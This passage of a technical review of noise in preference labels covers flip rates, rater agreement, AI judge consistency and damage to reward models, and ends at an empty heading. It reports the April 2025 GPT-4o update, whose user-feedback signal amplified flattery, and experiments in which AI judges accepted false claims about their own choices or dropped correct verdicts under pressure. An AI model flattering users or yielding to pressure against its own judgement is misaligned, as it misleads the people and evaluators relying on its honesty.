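# Noise in human feedback for AI systems, and how to estimate it when its size is unknown

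## What noise in a feedback signal is

Developers rely on judgements of quality to train AI systems, test them before release and monitor them afterwards. A person might pick the better of two chatbot answers, score a single answer, or click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Increasingly, a language model makes the judgement instead, or a program checks the answer automatically. Some judgements are wrong, and some would change if the same rater looked again. Researchers call this noise. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) defines it as "any unwanted variation that obscures the true label of a piece of data". This definition is a good start, but it doesn't specify who decides what is unwanted or whether a true label exists.

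### From judgements to a trained model

The method took its present shape in the experiments of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The researchers showed contractors pairs of video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. The contractors spent three to five seconds on the average pair. The researchers used these answers to fit a neural network that scored each clip, and they trained the robot or the game player to earn high scores.

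Developers of language models adopted this scheme under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good examples. The model then writes two responses to each prompt, and raters pick the better one. Each recorded choice is called a preference label. Developers use these labels to train a reward model, often a copy of the language model that outputs a single number, to score any response. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses earn high scores, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. Training raises the proxy reward, which is the score from the reward model, but developers care about the true reward, which is the quality that the score should measure.

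Rafailov and colleagues also showed how to train on preference labels without a separate reward model. Their method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), uses a formula that relates the best attainable language model in RLHF to the reward. The reward of a response equals β · log(π / π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Here π is the probability that the trained model produces the response, π_ref is the same probability for the starting model, and β sets how strongly training keeps the trained model close to the starting model. The prompt term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so DPO can replace the reward scores with β · log(π / π_ref) and fit the language model directly to the labels. Errors in the labels then reach the language model without passing through a reward model.

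Some datasets contain scores instead of choices. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analysed HelpSteer2, a public dataset in which three to five annotators rated each response from 1 to 5. A reward model can learn to predict such scores by least squares.

Ratings are used again after training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's checks before a launch. Experts spend time with the new model, and a small number of users try it while OpenAI looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between side-by-side responses, and how much they use it. Noise in the signal can therefore harm the model during training and then make the damage harder to detect in testing.

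### Bradley-Terry and the flip channel

To speak of errors in preference labels one needs a model of what the labels would be without them. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model. According to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Zermelo introduced it in 1929, with a number for each competitor's playing strength, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952. If response A has the score r_A and response B the score r_B, then

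P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The chance that a person picks the higher-scored option depends only on the difference between the two scores, called the margin. That chance is one half at a margin of 0, about 0.73 at 1, 0.8 at 1.39 and about 0.95 at 3. When the margin is small, people often disagree about which option is better.

The model therefore includes chance. Fang and colleagues note an equivalent formulation, in which an independent random amount drawn from a Gumbel distribution is added to each response's score and the response with the higher total wins. The model also assumes a single ranking, and violations of this assumption can be mistaken for noise. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices, even if every label records them perfectly.

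Errors in the labels come on top of this. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use the standard description. A rater's preference arises as Bradley-Terry prescribes, and then, with probability ε, the record shows the opposite. This ε is the flip rate. Information theorists call a rule for how a message gets garbled on its way a channel, and the rule here is the flip channel. If p is the Bradley-Terry probability that A wins, then

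P(recorded label favours A) = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

If p = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, the chance that the record favours A is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68. Without flips, 80 of 100 such labels would favour A and 20 would favour B. Flips turn 16 of the 80 into labels for B and 4 of the 20 into labels for A, which leaves 68 for A and 32 for B. Only 16 of the 32 labels for B are errors, since the other 16 correctly record a preference for B. Of the 68 labels for A, 4 are errors. Whether a label favours the better response therefore doesn't prove whether it was flipped.

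The channel moves every probability towards one half. The recorded share for A stays between ε and 1 − ε whatever the margin, and at ε = 0.5 the labels carry no information. Christiano and colleagues built such a ceiling into their 2017 reward model because people make mistakes even when the choice is obvious, whereas under plain Bradley-Terry the chance of choosing the worse clip approaches zero as the margin grows. They assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers are right, so this is equivalent to ε = 0.05 and caps the probability of choosing the better clip at 0.95.

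### Where the flips fall

The simplest assumption is that every label in the dataset has the same probability ε of being reversed, regardless of the pair and of which response is better. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, call this random symmetric noise and treat it as the standard case.

The flip rate may also depend on the true label. This matters most for feedback on single responses, such as thumbs. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use two rates: μ, the chance that a good response gets a negative label, and ν, the chance that a bad one gets a positive label. (In the language of medical tests, which fits AI judges well, 1 − μ is the judge's sensitivity, the share of good items that it accepts, and 1 − ν is its specificity, the share of bad items that it rejects.) If a share g of the responses is good, the share of positive labels is

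(1 − μ − ν)g + ν.

When μ = ν, this is the flip channel again. Now suppose the rates are unequal: 80% of responses are good, and users wrongly mark down 5% of the good ones and wrongly approve 30% of the bad ones. The share of positive ratings is then 0.65 × 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.82, so the system looks better than it is. Symmetric flips would have pulled the share down from 80% towards one half.

Liang and colleagues argue that for comparisons, two error rates reduce to one. Swapping the positions of the two responses also swaps the true label, so "first is better" and "second is better" are not really different classes. If raters err 10% of the time when the better response comes first and 30% when it comes second, and both orders are equally common, the overall flip rate is 20%. The argument is sound for the average, but a single rate discards information about which labels deserve more trust,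 which can be recovered from the order in which the rater saw the responses. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) accordingly allows for two rates in its analysis of preference labels.

The most realistic assumption, and the most awkward, is probably that the flip rate differs from item to item. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a user asks for a meeting at 10 AM and one response puts it at 2 PM, so hardly anyone will pick the wrong response. In another, one response offers practical help and the other sympathy, and raters' labels vary. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore give each comparison its own reliability, which is 1 minus its flip rate. At a reliability of 1 the label certainly matches the preference, and at 0 it is certainly reversed. At one half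 the label carries no information, as when a rater sees a tie but has to choose.

### Error, bias and disagreement

Numerical ratings call for a different description, since a score can be off by a little or by a lot. The usual one is additive:

rating = true quality + b + e.

Here e is random error, different on every occasion and zero on average, while b is systematic error, which recurs in the same direction. Statisticians call b bias. If the random errors are independent and have a typical size of s, then in the mean of n ratings their typical size is s/√n. Say s is one point and b is half a point. A hundred ratings reduce the random part to a tenth of a point, and the half point stays exactly where it was. (The ends of a scale can turn the one into the other. A response that deserves a 5 out of 5 can only receive too low a rating, so slips that are random in origin drag its average down.)

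Majority votes on preference labels work the same way. If raters independently choose the wrong label with probability 0.2, the majority of three is wrong about 10% of the time and the majority of five about 6%. But if a fluent but false answer misleads each rater with probability 0.6 on some item, the majority of five is wrong 68% of the time. Adding more votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong on that item, while the raters' growing agreement makes the label look more reliable.

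OpenAI encountered systematic error in user feedback in April 2025, when it released an update to its GPT-4o model. Among several changes, the update's training added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI later wrote that such feedback can favour agreeable answers and had likely amplified the model's shift towards flattery. Users in the trial before launch had also seemed to like the model. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after the rollout.

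In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) divide disagreement between raters into annotation errors, such as a misclick or a misread instruction, and human label variation, where raters differ because the task is ambiguous or because they value different things. Better training and clearer guidelines reduce the errors, but Xu, Santosh and Plank argue that the variation should be preserved. They object that the major public preference datasets either use one annotator per item or merge several annotators' labels into one, so users of the data can't tell errors from variation.

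When raters have different preferences, averaging has no error to remove. If 60% of people prefer the short answer and 40% the long one, adding raters gives a more precise estimate of the 60%, and that figure is correct. It misleads only if someone takes it to mean that the short answer is better and the 40% are mistaken. But the same 60-40 split would also arise if everyone preferred the short answer and 40% of the labels were flipped. One label from each of many people cannot distinguish these cases, so whether a rater counts as noise depends on what is assumed about the true preference. Pan and colleagues, in their example of practical help against sympathy, count the rater who picks sympathy as a source of noise because they assume that the true preference favours help. Xu and colleagues would presumably count the same rater as a person with a different view.

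Zhang and colleagues examined cases from two datasets where annotators disagreed, and attributed more than 75% of them to legitimate causes such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt. In one case, the user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the annotators split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. This is decent evidence against treating all disagreement as error, but it relies on the researchers' own judgment of why the annotators disagreed. When three of the researchers classified 50 more cases from each dataset, they agreed with one another only moderately.

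Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question whether disagreement between raters always reflects a difference in values. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that they often form a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. When two such raters disagree, they seem to hold different values, but both might answer differently next month. Other raters are consistent but measure the wrong thing, for instance when one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Asking them again would not reveal the problem, because each would repeat the same answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that averaging recovers the signal when raters understand the question in the same way, hold stable views on it, and use a form that does not distort their answers.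 They think that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality meet these conditions, and that judgements about values often fail them.

The boundaries are therefore less clear than the formula with b and e suggests. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the annotators, and notes that they interact; for example, an ambiguous text can divide readers by the groups they belong to. Such variation is systematic, so a model can learn it. Developers have to decide whether they want the model to learn it based on the system's purpose, because no statistic can answer that question.

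### The missing number

Once a developer has decided what should count as an error, most methods of correcting for it require knowing how much error there is. Chowdhury and colleagues derive a version of DPO in which the effects of flipped labels cancel on average. Its formula divides by 1 − 2ε, where ε is the flip rate, which they assume is known. In practice they tune ε by trying several values and keeping the one that does best on data held back from training. Liang and colleagues discard suspicious labels, but someone must first choose what share to discard. Luo and colleagues need no flip rate, but they do have to set how strongly the fitted model must contradict a label before the label loses weight.

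The assumed noise rate ε strongly affects how the labels should be read. For the pair where 68% of the labels favour A, inverting the flip channel gives p = (0.68 − ε) / (1 − 2ε). If ε is 0.1, then p is 0.725, a moderate preference for A. If ε is 0.2, p is 0.8, and if ε is 0.3, p is 0.95, a very strong one. The data are the same in each case, and whether any amount of such data could reveal ε depends on what else one is willing to assume. Pan and colleagues hold that rates which vary from item to item are in general impossible to determine from noisy feedback alone, so they add a small set of carefully checked labels. Developers seldom know how much noise their own data contain, so they have to learn what they can about it and then decide how far to trust a signal whose error they know only roughly or not at all.

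## How inconsistent human raters and AI judges are

Researchers have often measured how frequently two judgements of the same item differ, which is easier to observe than the flip rate. The second judgement may come from another rater, from the same rater on another day, or from the same rater after a change that shouldn't matter, such as new wording or a different order. These comparisons don't measure error directly, since two judgements can agree and both be wrong.

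### Between raters

*Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) puts agreement between crowdworkers at about 60 to 70% in the early preference datasets, citing reports from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) takes a figure of 63% from the same Anthropic report, but describes it as agreement between the company's researchers and its annotators. These comparisons differ because a researcher and a crowdworker can disagree when they understand the instructions differently, even if the crowdworkers agree among themselves.

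Some agreement also comes from luck. Two people who toss coins to choose between two responses agree half the time, so 63% is not far above guessing. Statisticians therefore rescale agreement with a coefficient called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

κ is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they agree perfectly. If chance agreement is 50%, an observed agreement of 63% gives κ = 0.26. Chance agreement rises when one label dominates. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives the example of two labels, one of which applies to 95% of items. Two raters who assign labels at random in those proportions agree 90.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

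Newer figures for agreement among human raters vary a lot. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and all three agreed on 57.8%. They agreed more on law (κ = 0.50) than on the arts (κ = 0.35). In *AttuneBench* (2026), three raters compared responses in emotional conversations, and two of them agreed no more often than expected by chance. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators chose among four labels, and all three picked the same one for 39% of items. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) also used four labels, but its three annotators followed an explicit protocol with four criteria, and all three agreed on 70 of 100 items.

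| Study | Labels to choose from | How often two raters agree | κ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *AttuneBench* | 2 | 57.6% | −0.02 to 0.23 |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | 2 | 71.4% | 0.43 |
| *SocialArena* | 4 | 57% | 0.42 |
| *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* | 4 | 78% | 0.71 |

The two percentages for four labels follow from the published shares of unanimous and split votes. The κ for *SocialArena* assumes that guessers would use all four labels equally often, and the true κ is lower if some labels are more common than others. By κ, the 57% in *SocialArena* is about as good as the 71.4% among the experts, while the same percentage in *AttuneBench* is close to guessing. Clear criteria probably help, although the tasks differ too much to isolate their effect. *TaP* (2025) reports human agreement of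 almost 80% on 300 comparisons.

A model can agree with people more often than they agree with one another, so the 71.4% that the study of research reports treats as a practical upper bound for any model trained on its labels is too low. If 80% of raters prefer report A, two raters agree with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, but a model that always picks A agrees with 80% of the raters.

Averages are also much steadier than single labels. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had people compare ways of placing advertisements in chatbot answers, then repeatedly split the data into random halves and estimated the overall preferences from each half. The reliability was 0.966 without an advertising label and 0.975 with one, where 1 would mean perfect reproducibility. High reliability doesn't rule out systematic error, which would appear in both halves.

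### Sorting doubtful labels by cause

Agreement rates don't show why raters differ. Yeh, Tao and colleagues examined this in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (2024), using Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a public dataset of about 160,000 comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They took eight reward models that scored well on a public benchmark and, for each label, counted how many gave the higher score to the response the annotator chose. None did for 7.11% of the labels, and only one to three did for another 18.66%. Together, these labels made up 39% of the harmlessness data but 21% of the helpfulness data.

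A committee of models can be wrong too, so Yeh and colleagues had three people relabel 160 of the items, 40 from each of four levels of support. These annotators could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad, and they explained their choices. The researchers then looked for causes in three sets of problem cases.

In the first set, where no reward model supported the original label and the new annotators also voted against it, 64% of the cases were plain mistakes. In one, a user who liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other activities, and the original annotator preferred the response that suggested board games again. Where the new annotators disagreed among themselves, mistakes explained only 2% of the cases. More common causes were different thresholds for a good response (37%), different criteria (29%) and questions of taste, such as where to travel (28%).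 Where the new annotators found both responses bad, the original annotators had still been required to pick one. These responses were usually judged bad because both contained harmful suggestions (39%) or false or irrelevant information (36%).

So outright errors seem to concentrate where the whole committee disagrees with the label, while weaker disagreement more often involves standards and taste. The percentages are rough, because the 64% is based on at most 40 items. Wang and colleagues found a similar total when they trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF itself. For about 25% of the labels, the models' average score favoured the rejected response. This gives only limited support to the estimate, since a model can also disagree with a label because the model is wrong.

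### The same rater, asked again

Asking a rater to judge the same pair twice shows how consistent they are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again three days after their first session, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Choices they had first marked "slightly better" were less stable, so the researchers kept only the "much better" ones for testing their models.

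The other 32% may not all be reversals, because participants could also answer "about the same". With 75 comparisons, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. Still, these people matched their own earlier choices about as often as the experts on research reports matched one another. If that holds more widely, a good part of the disagreement between raters comes from each rater's own inconsistency.

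Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings by the same person in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale, and in PluriHarms they scored how harmful a prompt was. The researchers counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent when the same annotator scored two semantically similar items at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (36%) were. An appendix reports a rate of about 55% for PRISM using many more pairs at the same similarity threshold, so the PRISM rate depends heavily on which pairs are counted.

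The PluriHarms figure has a different weakness, because Ghafouri and colleagues themselves consider one prompt more harmful than the other in four of the seven pairs it rests on. An annotator who scores those two prompts 20 points apart may be responding to a real difference in harm. The three pairs that make the same request in different words are a better test of consistency. On these, 29% of the paired ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. The change in wording also moved the average rating for the reactor prompts from 79.6 to 64.7, which random errors would not do. For two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, only 5% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

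Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four types of response and propose a check for each.

| Type of response | What happens | Check | Cases in PRISM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude | The rater has no opinion but has to answer | Show the same item again later | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out | Show the same content in other words | 14 |
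| Measurement artifact | The rater misreads the item, misuses the scale or takes a shortcut | Change the order of presentation | 4 |
| Genuine preference | The rater holds a real view, though perhaps not a settled one | Look for steady answers on the other checks and a coherent position across related items | 1 |

The last column covers 44 cases in which an annotator gave the same response to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. All of them fail the first check, so the researchers sorted them by reading the content. One annotator scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed this as a non-attitude, because a greeting offers little to have an opinion about. Another annotator gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classed that as a constructed preference, because a reader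 can see the answer as balanced or evasive. They classed all the inconsistencies on generic content as non-attitudes, which almost follows from the definition.

### Filtering out inconsistent raters

A developer might drop annotators who are less consistent than others. Ghafouri and colleagues tested how that would affect the harm ratings in PluriHarms, using another measure of inconsistency. They grouped the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and divided the variance of an annotator's ratings within a theme by the variance expected in a random selection of that annotator's ratings. A high ratio counts as inconsistency.

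For 18.6% of prompts, filtering out the annotators with high ratios reversed the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. According to the paper's abstract, filtering also shifts mean ratings by over 13 points, but in the detailed results, 13.19 points is the gap between the more consistent and the less consistent half of the annotators. Removing the less consistent half would shift the overall mean by about half that gap.

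Such a filter probably removes real opinions as well as noise. The less consistent annotators were also more permissive, so dropping them makes the verdicts stricter. This is a correction if they were permissive because they clicked carelessly, but it discards a real opinion if they had thought about the prompts and found most of them harmless. The ratio doesn't distinguish between these cases. It can also penalise good judgement, because an annotator who separates mild from serious requests within one theme gets a higher ratio than one who gives them all the same score.

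The data don't show a separate group of bad annotators either. The ratios vary smoothly from person to person, and most annotators were more consistent than random grouping would predict. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences, which suggests that the filter wouldn't exclude one social group. In a simulation with five votes per prompt, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half voted. Some of these verdicts were presumably so close that leaving out any large set of voters could change them. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

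### Choice blindness

Wu tested whether raters notice when their recorded choice is wrong. Psychologists had already shown that people often fail to notice when an experimenter secretly swaps the photograph of a face they have just chosen for one they rejected, and then give reasons for choosing the rejected face. This is called choice blindness. Wu recruited 50 participants online and asked each to choose between the responses in 20 pairs from HH-RLHF. For four of the pairs, the page that asked for a reason showed only the rejected response and presented it as the participant's choice.

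Participants missed 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 of the 50 participants spotted none. The original labels may still be right, because participants made their choices before the swap and their written reasons suggest that many of these choices were real. In 34.5% of the swapped trials, the participant didn't object but described the response they had originally chosen. In another 35.5%, the reason was too vague to trace, and in only 21% did it refer to the swapped text. AI raters did most of this sorting, with a manual check. One participant picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as specific and accurate, although it contained factual errors.

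Even that participant might have made the same choice again a week later. Wu did not repeat any comparisons, so the experiment reveals little about whether preferences are stable. It does show that a lack of complaints, or even a plausible written reason, is weak evidence that a label records what the rater chose. A software fault could reverse labels without the raters noticing. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples, and the bug was found only by manual inspection months after release.

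Another of Wu's results bears more directly on the labels. The participants' own choices matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, below the 63% between Anthropic's researchers and annotators. Wu had selected the pairs for length, among other things, so they may have been harder than average, and a mismatch doesn't reveal which side erred. But it is a low figure for labels that developers have used to train reward models. (Wu's further experiments, in which reward models learn from deliberately reversed labels, concern the damage that such errors do.)

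### AI judges

Researchers can ask an AI judge the same question as often as they like, and its answers vary because language models normally choose each word partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three openly available models three times each with identical settings. On MT-Bench, where a judge compares two chatbots' conversations, the most consistent model gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the items. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that verdicts on identical comparisons changed 13.6% of the time on average, and more than 20% of the time for 28% of the questions. On average, a majority vote needed 11 runs to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50 runs.

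AI judges can still vary between runs at a temperature of 0, which should remove the randomness. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge 50 pairs of responses ten times each at this setting. The verdict never changed on 40 of the pairs, but on the other ten, any two runs disagreed about a third of the time. The overall winner was the same in every run. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, also repeated its AI ratings ten times. The uncertainty in the average scores was small compared with the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring models, but about as large as the gap between models next to each other in the ranking.

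Greater consistency does not make a judge more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier had models check summaries for factual errors, and measured accuracy as the average of sensitivity and specificity. The best model scored 79.4% in a single run with random sampling, 79.2% without sampling, and 80.6% with a majority vote over three sampled runs. Without sampling, most of a judge's errors become systematic, so repeated runs no longer reveal them.

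The order of the responses can produce this kind of hidden error. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compares 14 judges, with repeatability measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable on MT-Bench, with an alpha of 0.992. Yet swapping the two responses changed its verdict on 19% of the items there and on 37% in a second benchmark, JudgeBench. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 the figures were between 2% and 4%, so better judges have largely overcome this particular weakness. (People have it as well. Wu recalls an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one.)

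All 14 judges had an alpha above 0.9 on MT-Bench, whereas the three models Haldar and Hockenmaier tested reached at most 0.563. Model improvements are unlikely to explain the whole gap, since Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.954 and its close predecessor Llama 3.1 70B only 0.265. Different prompts and sampling settings probably account for much of it, so a published consistency figure may not apply to a developer's own setup.

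Different AI judges also tend to agree with one another more than people do. In *TaP*, AI annotators agreed on more than 90% of comparisons. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, two AI judges gave exactly the same rating 57 to 61% of the time, while two people did so 46 to 53% of the time. However, one of the human raters matched the AI judges on only 37 to 42% of the items. The judges' agreement alone can't show whether they share an error or just use the scale in the same way.

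Wu also ran a version of the choice-blindness experiment on fifteen AI judges from 2024 and 2025. Each judge picked the better of two responses and gave its reasons. Wu then replied as if the judge had picked the other response and asked it to elaborate. Nine of the fifteen accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4 to 33%. When the judge's first answer was only a letter, without reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Wu infers that some models only compare the claim with their own earlier text, while others go back to the two responses.

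Open pressure had a much larger effect. Wu correctly stated which response the judge had chosen, said that the other was much better, and asked the judge to reconsider. The median acceptance rate was 91.4% across the thirteen models given the correct version of this test. A judge that compares two responses once, in a fresh conversation, faces no such pressure, so the result matters more for systems in which the judge sees a user's opinion or another model's verdict before giving its own.

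## What label noise does to reward models and trained models

A wrong label affects training most when the model already ranks the two responses correctly. In reward-model training and in DPO, every label moves the fitted margin towards the recorded choice, and the step is larger when the model gave that choice a lower probability. Suppose the model gives response A a 95% chance of beating B. A label for A then has a weight of 0.05 and a label for B a weight of 0.95, which is 19 times as large. This weighting is sensible when the label is right, because it makes the largest corrections where the model is most mistaken, but Liang and colleagues warn that it can amplify the error when the label is wrong.

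### How uniform flips shrink margins

Over many labels, the steps towards A and the steps towards B cancel out once the fitted probability equals the recorded share of labels for A. Flips distort that share, and Liang and colleagues prove that, for flip rates ε below one half, the best-fitting DPO model therefore misses the true probability p by

2ε|p − 1/2|,

always in the direction of one half. If 20% of labels are flipped, a true probability of 0.95 becomes 0.77 and one of 0.6 becomes 0.56. The margins fall from 2.94 to 1.21 and from 0.41 to 0.24. Every margin shrinks but none changes sign, so the better response still comes out ahead.

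The theorem applies to a model with unlimited data that can match every recorded share. When data is limited, flips also matter because they make each label less informative. On close calls, a noisy label carries roughly (1 − 2ε)² as much information as a clean one, because flips shrink the recorded share's distance from one half by a factor of 1 − 2ε while the random variation stays about the same. A set of 100,000 labels is then as informative as about 64,000 clean ones at a flip rate of 10%, 36,000 at 20%, 16,000 at 30% and 4,000 at 40%. A developer with plenty of data might therefore notice little as the flip rate starts to rise, then see a steep decline.

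Most datasets have one label per pair, so a reward model can average out label noise only across similar pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that reward models tend to memorise wrong labels instead. A model that has memorised a wrong label ranks that pair in the wrong order.

### When the flip rate depends on the item

In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) give each comparison its own flip rate, as Luo and colleagues do. If the flip rate for a pair is above one half, the model learns the wrong order for that pair. For example, if 80% of people prefer A and the flip rate is 0.6, only 44% of the labels favour A. An average flip rate hides such cases. An average of 20% could mean 20% on every pair, which leaves the ranking intact, or 80% on a quarter of the pairs and none on the rest, which reverses the order within each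 pair in that quarter.

Uneven noise can distort a reward model even if every noise rate is below one half, because it shrinks some margins more than others and the model has to fit all of them with one set of scores. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, prove that a certain kind of loss keeps the same optimum under such noise, but the cross-entropy loss of standard reward models has no such guarantee.

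A model can also learn errors that follow a visible feature. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) deliberately introduces such errors by reversing pairs according to response length, so that the labels favour shorter answers. Those labels contain no information that would distinguish the error from a real preference for brevity.

### Stable accuracy, shrinking margins

Wu measured how randomly flipping training labels affects reward models trained on HH-RLHF. The models were DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). Wu flipped 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the 160,800 training labels and left the 8,552 test pairs unchanged. Wu ran each condition with five random seeds for DeBERTa and three for Gemma.

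Swapping 16.3% of the labels halved the average margin between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses for DeBERTa, and swapping 32.6% halved it for Gemma. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen response scored higher, fell far less. DeBERTa's accuracy dropped by 0.9 percentage points at 10% swaps, 2.5 at 20%, 4.5 at 30%, and 17.4 at 50%, where it reached chance.

Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it doesn't show whether margins are shrinking. By the shrinkage formula, a margin that corresponds to a probability of 0.95 should halve at a flip rate of about 15%, and a margin close to zero should halve at 25%. DeBERTa's results fit this range, while Gemma's margins shrank less than the formula predicts. Wu suggests that larger models may be more robust, but the two models also differ in architecture, so size may not be the reason.

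Rankings of individual pairs also changed more than overall accuracy did. With 10% of the labels swapped, DeBERTa ranked 11.3% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6.1% of the pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these changes probably reflect ordinary variation between training runs. The correlation between a response's length and its score also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped.

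Errors in the test labels also make the damage look smaller. Wu estimates that 10 to 15% of the original HH-RLHF labels are already wrong. If 15% of the test labels are wrong, measured differences in accuracy are only 70% of the true ones, so the measured difference of 0.9 points corresponds to about 1.3. Comparing the model directly with a clean one would reveal the corruption more reliably. A standard statistical test detected it in 64% of comparisons when 10% of the labels were swapped, and in all of them when 20% were. But developers with noisy labels seldom have a clean model to compare with.

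### Close calls and clear cases

Wu also swapped 30% of the labels selectively, choosing either the pairs with the largest margins or those with the smallest. The large-margin swaps left the signal largely intact, while the small-margin swaps nearly destroyed it in both models. For DeBERTa, the large-margin swaps changed 23% of the test verdicts. The small-margin swaps changed 40%, almost as many as the 44% changed by randomly swapping half the labels.

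One reason is that a small error can reverse a close call but not a comparison with a large margin. Wu adds that a reward model learns a disproportionate amount from close calls. Correct labels on clear cases soon have little effect on training because the model already predicts them, so it has to learn finer distinctions from the close calls. If the labels on those close calls are all reversed, the model learns the finer distinctions backwards.

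These reasons don't fully explain the result. A swapped label on a clear case has a large weight, so it should also do considerable harm. If raters really split 55 to 45 on a pair, reversing all their labels moves the recorded share by only ten points. HH-RLHF has one label per pair, so the margins presumably came from a model's scores, and raters may have seen real differences that were hard for the model to learn. The size of the effect needs replication.

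Wu's experiment is also harsher than ordinary confusion, because every selected label was wrong, whereas a rater who can't tell two responses apart still picks the better one half the time. The experiment is closer to what happens when a misleading cue, such as length or confident wording, leads raters to pick the worse response in close comparisons.

### Errors that follow features

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested several such patterns on simulated robots. A scripted teacher compared pairs of short movement sequences and preferred the one with the higher true reward. The researchers then corrupted 10 to 40% of the labels. Depending on the run, the errors fell mainly on pairs of similar sequences, on pairs that differed strongly in the forces at the robot's joints, or on pairs about which the current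 reward model was least certain. The researchers also used language models as teachers and found that the models' errors resembled this feature-dependent noise.

The experiments focused mainly on RIME, a method that tries to detect and discard wrong labels. RIME was designed for labels flipped uniformly at random, where a wrong label tends to stand out because it contradicts what the model has learned from similar pairs. Errors that depend on a feature of the data can look like part of the pattern the model is learning. With errors of this kind, RIME's performance fell significantly in some settings, and methods without an explicit noise filter did better in most.

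Feature-dependent noise wasn't always worse than uniform noise. On the Walker robot, errors tied to joint forces did less harm to RIME than uniform flips at the same rate, and the advantage grew as the noise increased. So a filter can fail or succeed at the same overall flip rate, depending on where the errors fall. (Training losses that correct for flips, which a later section covers, face a similar problem when they assume one rate for all items.)

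### Why the proxy's scores keep rising

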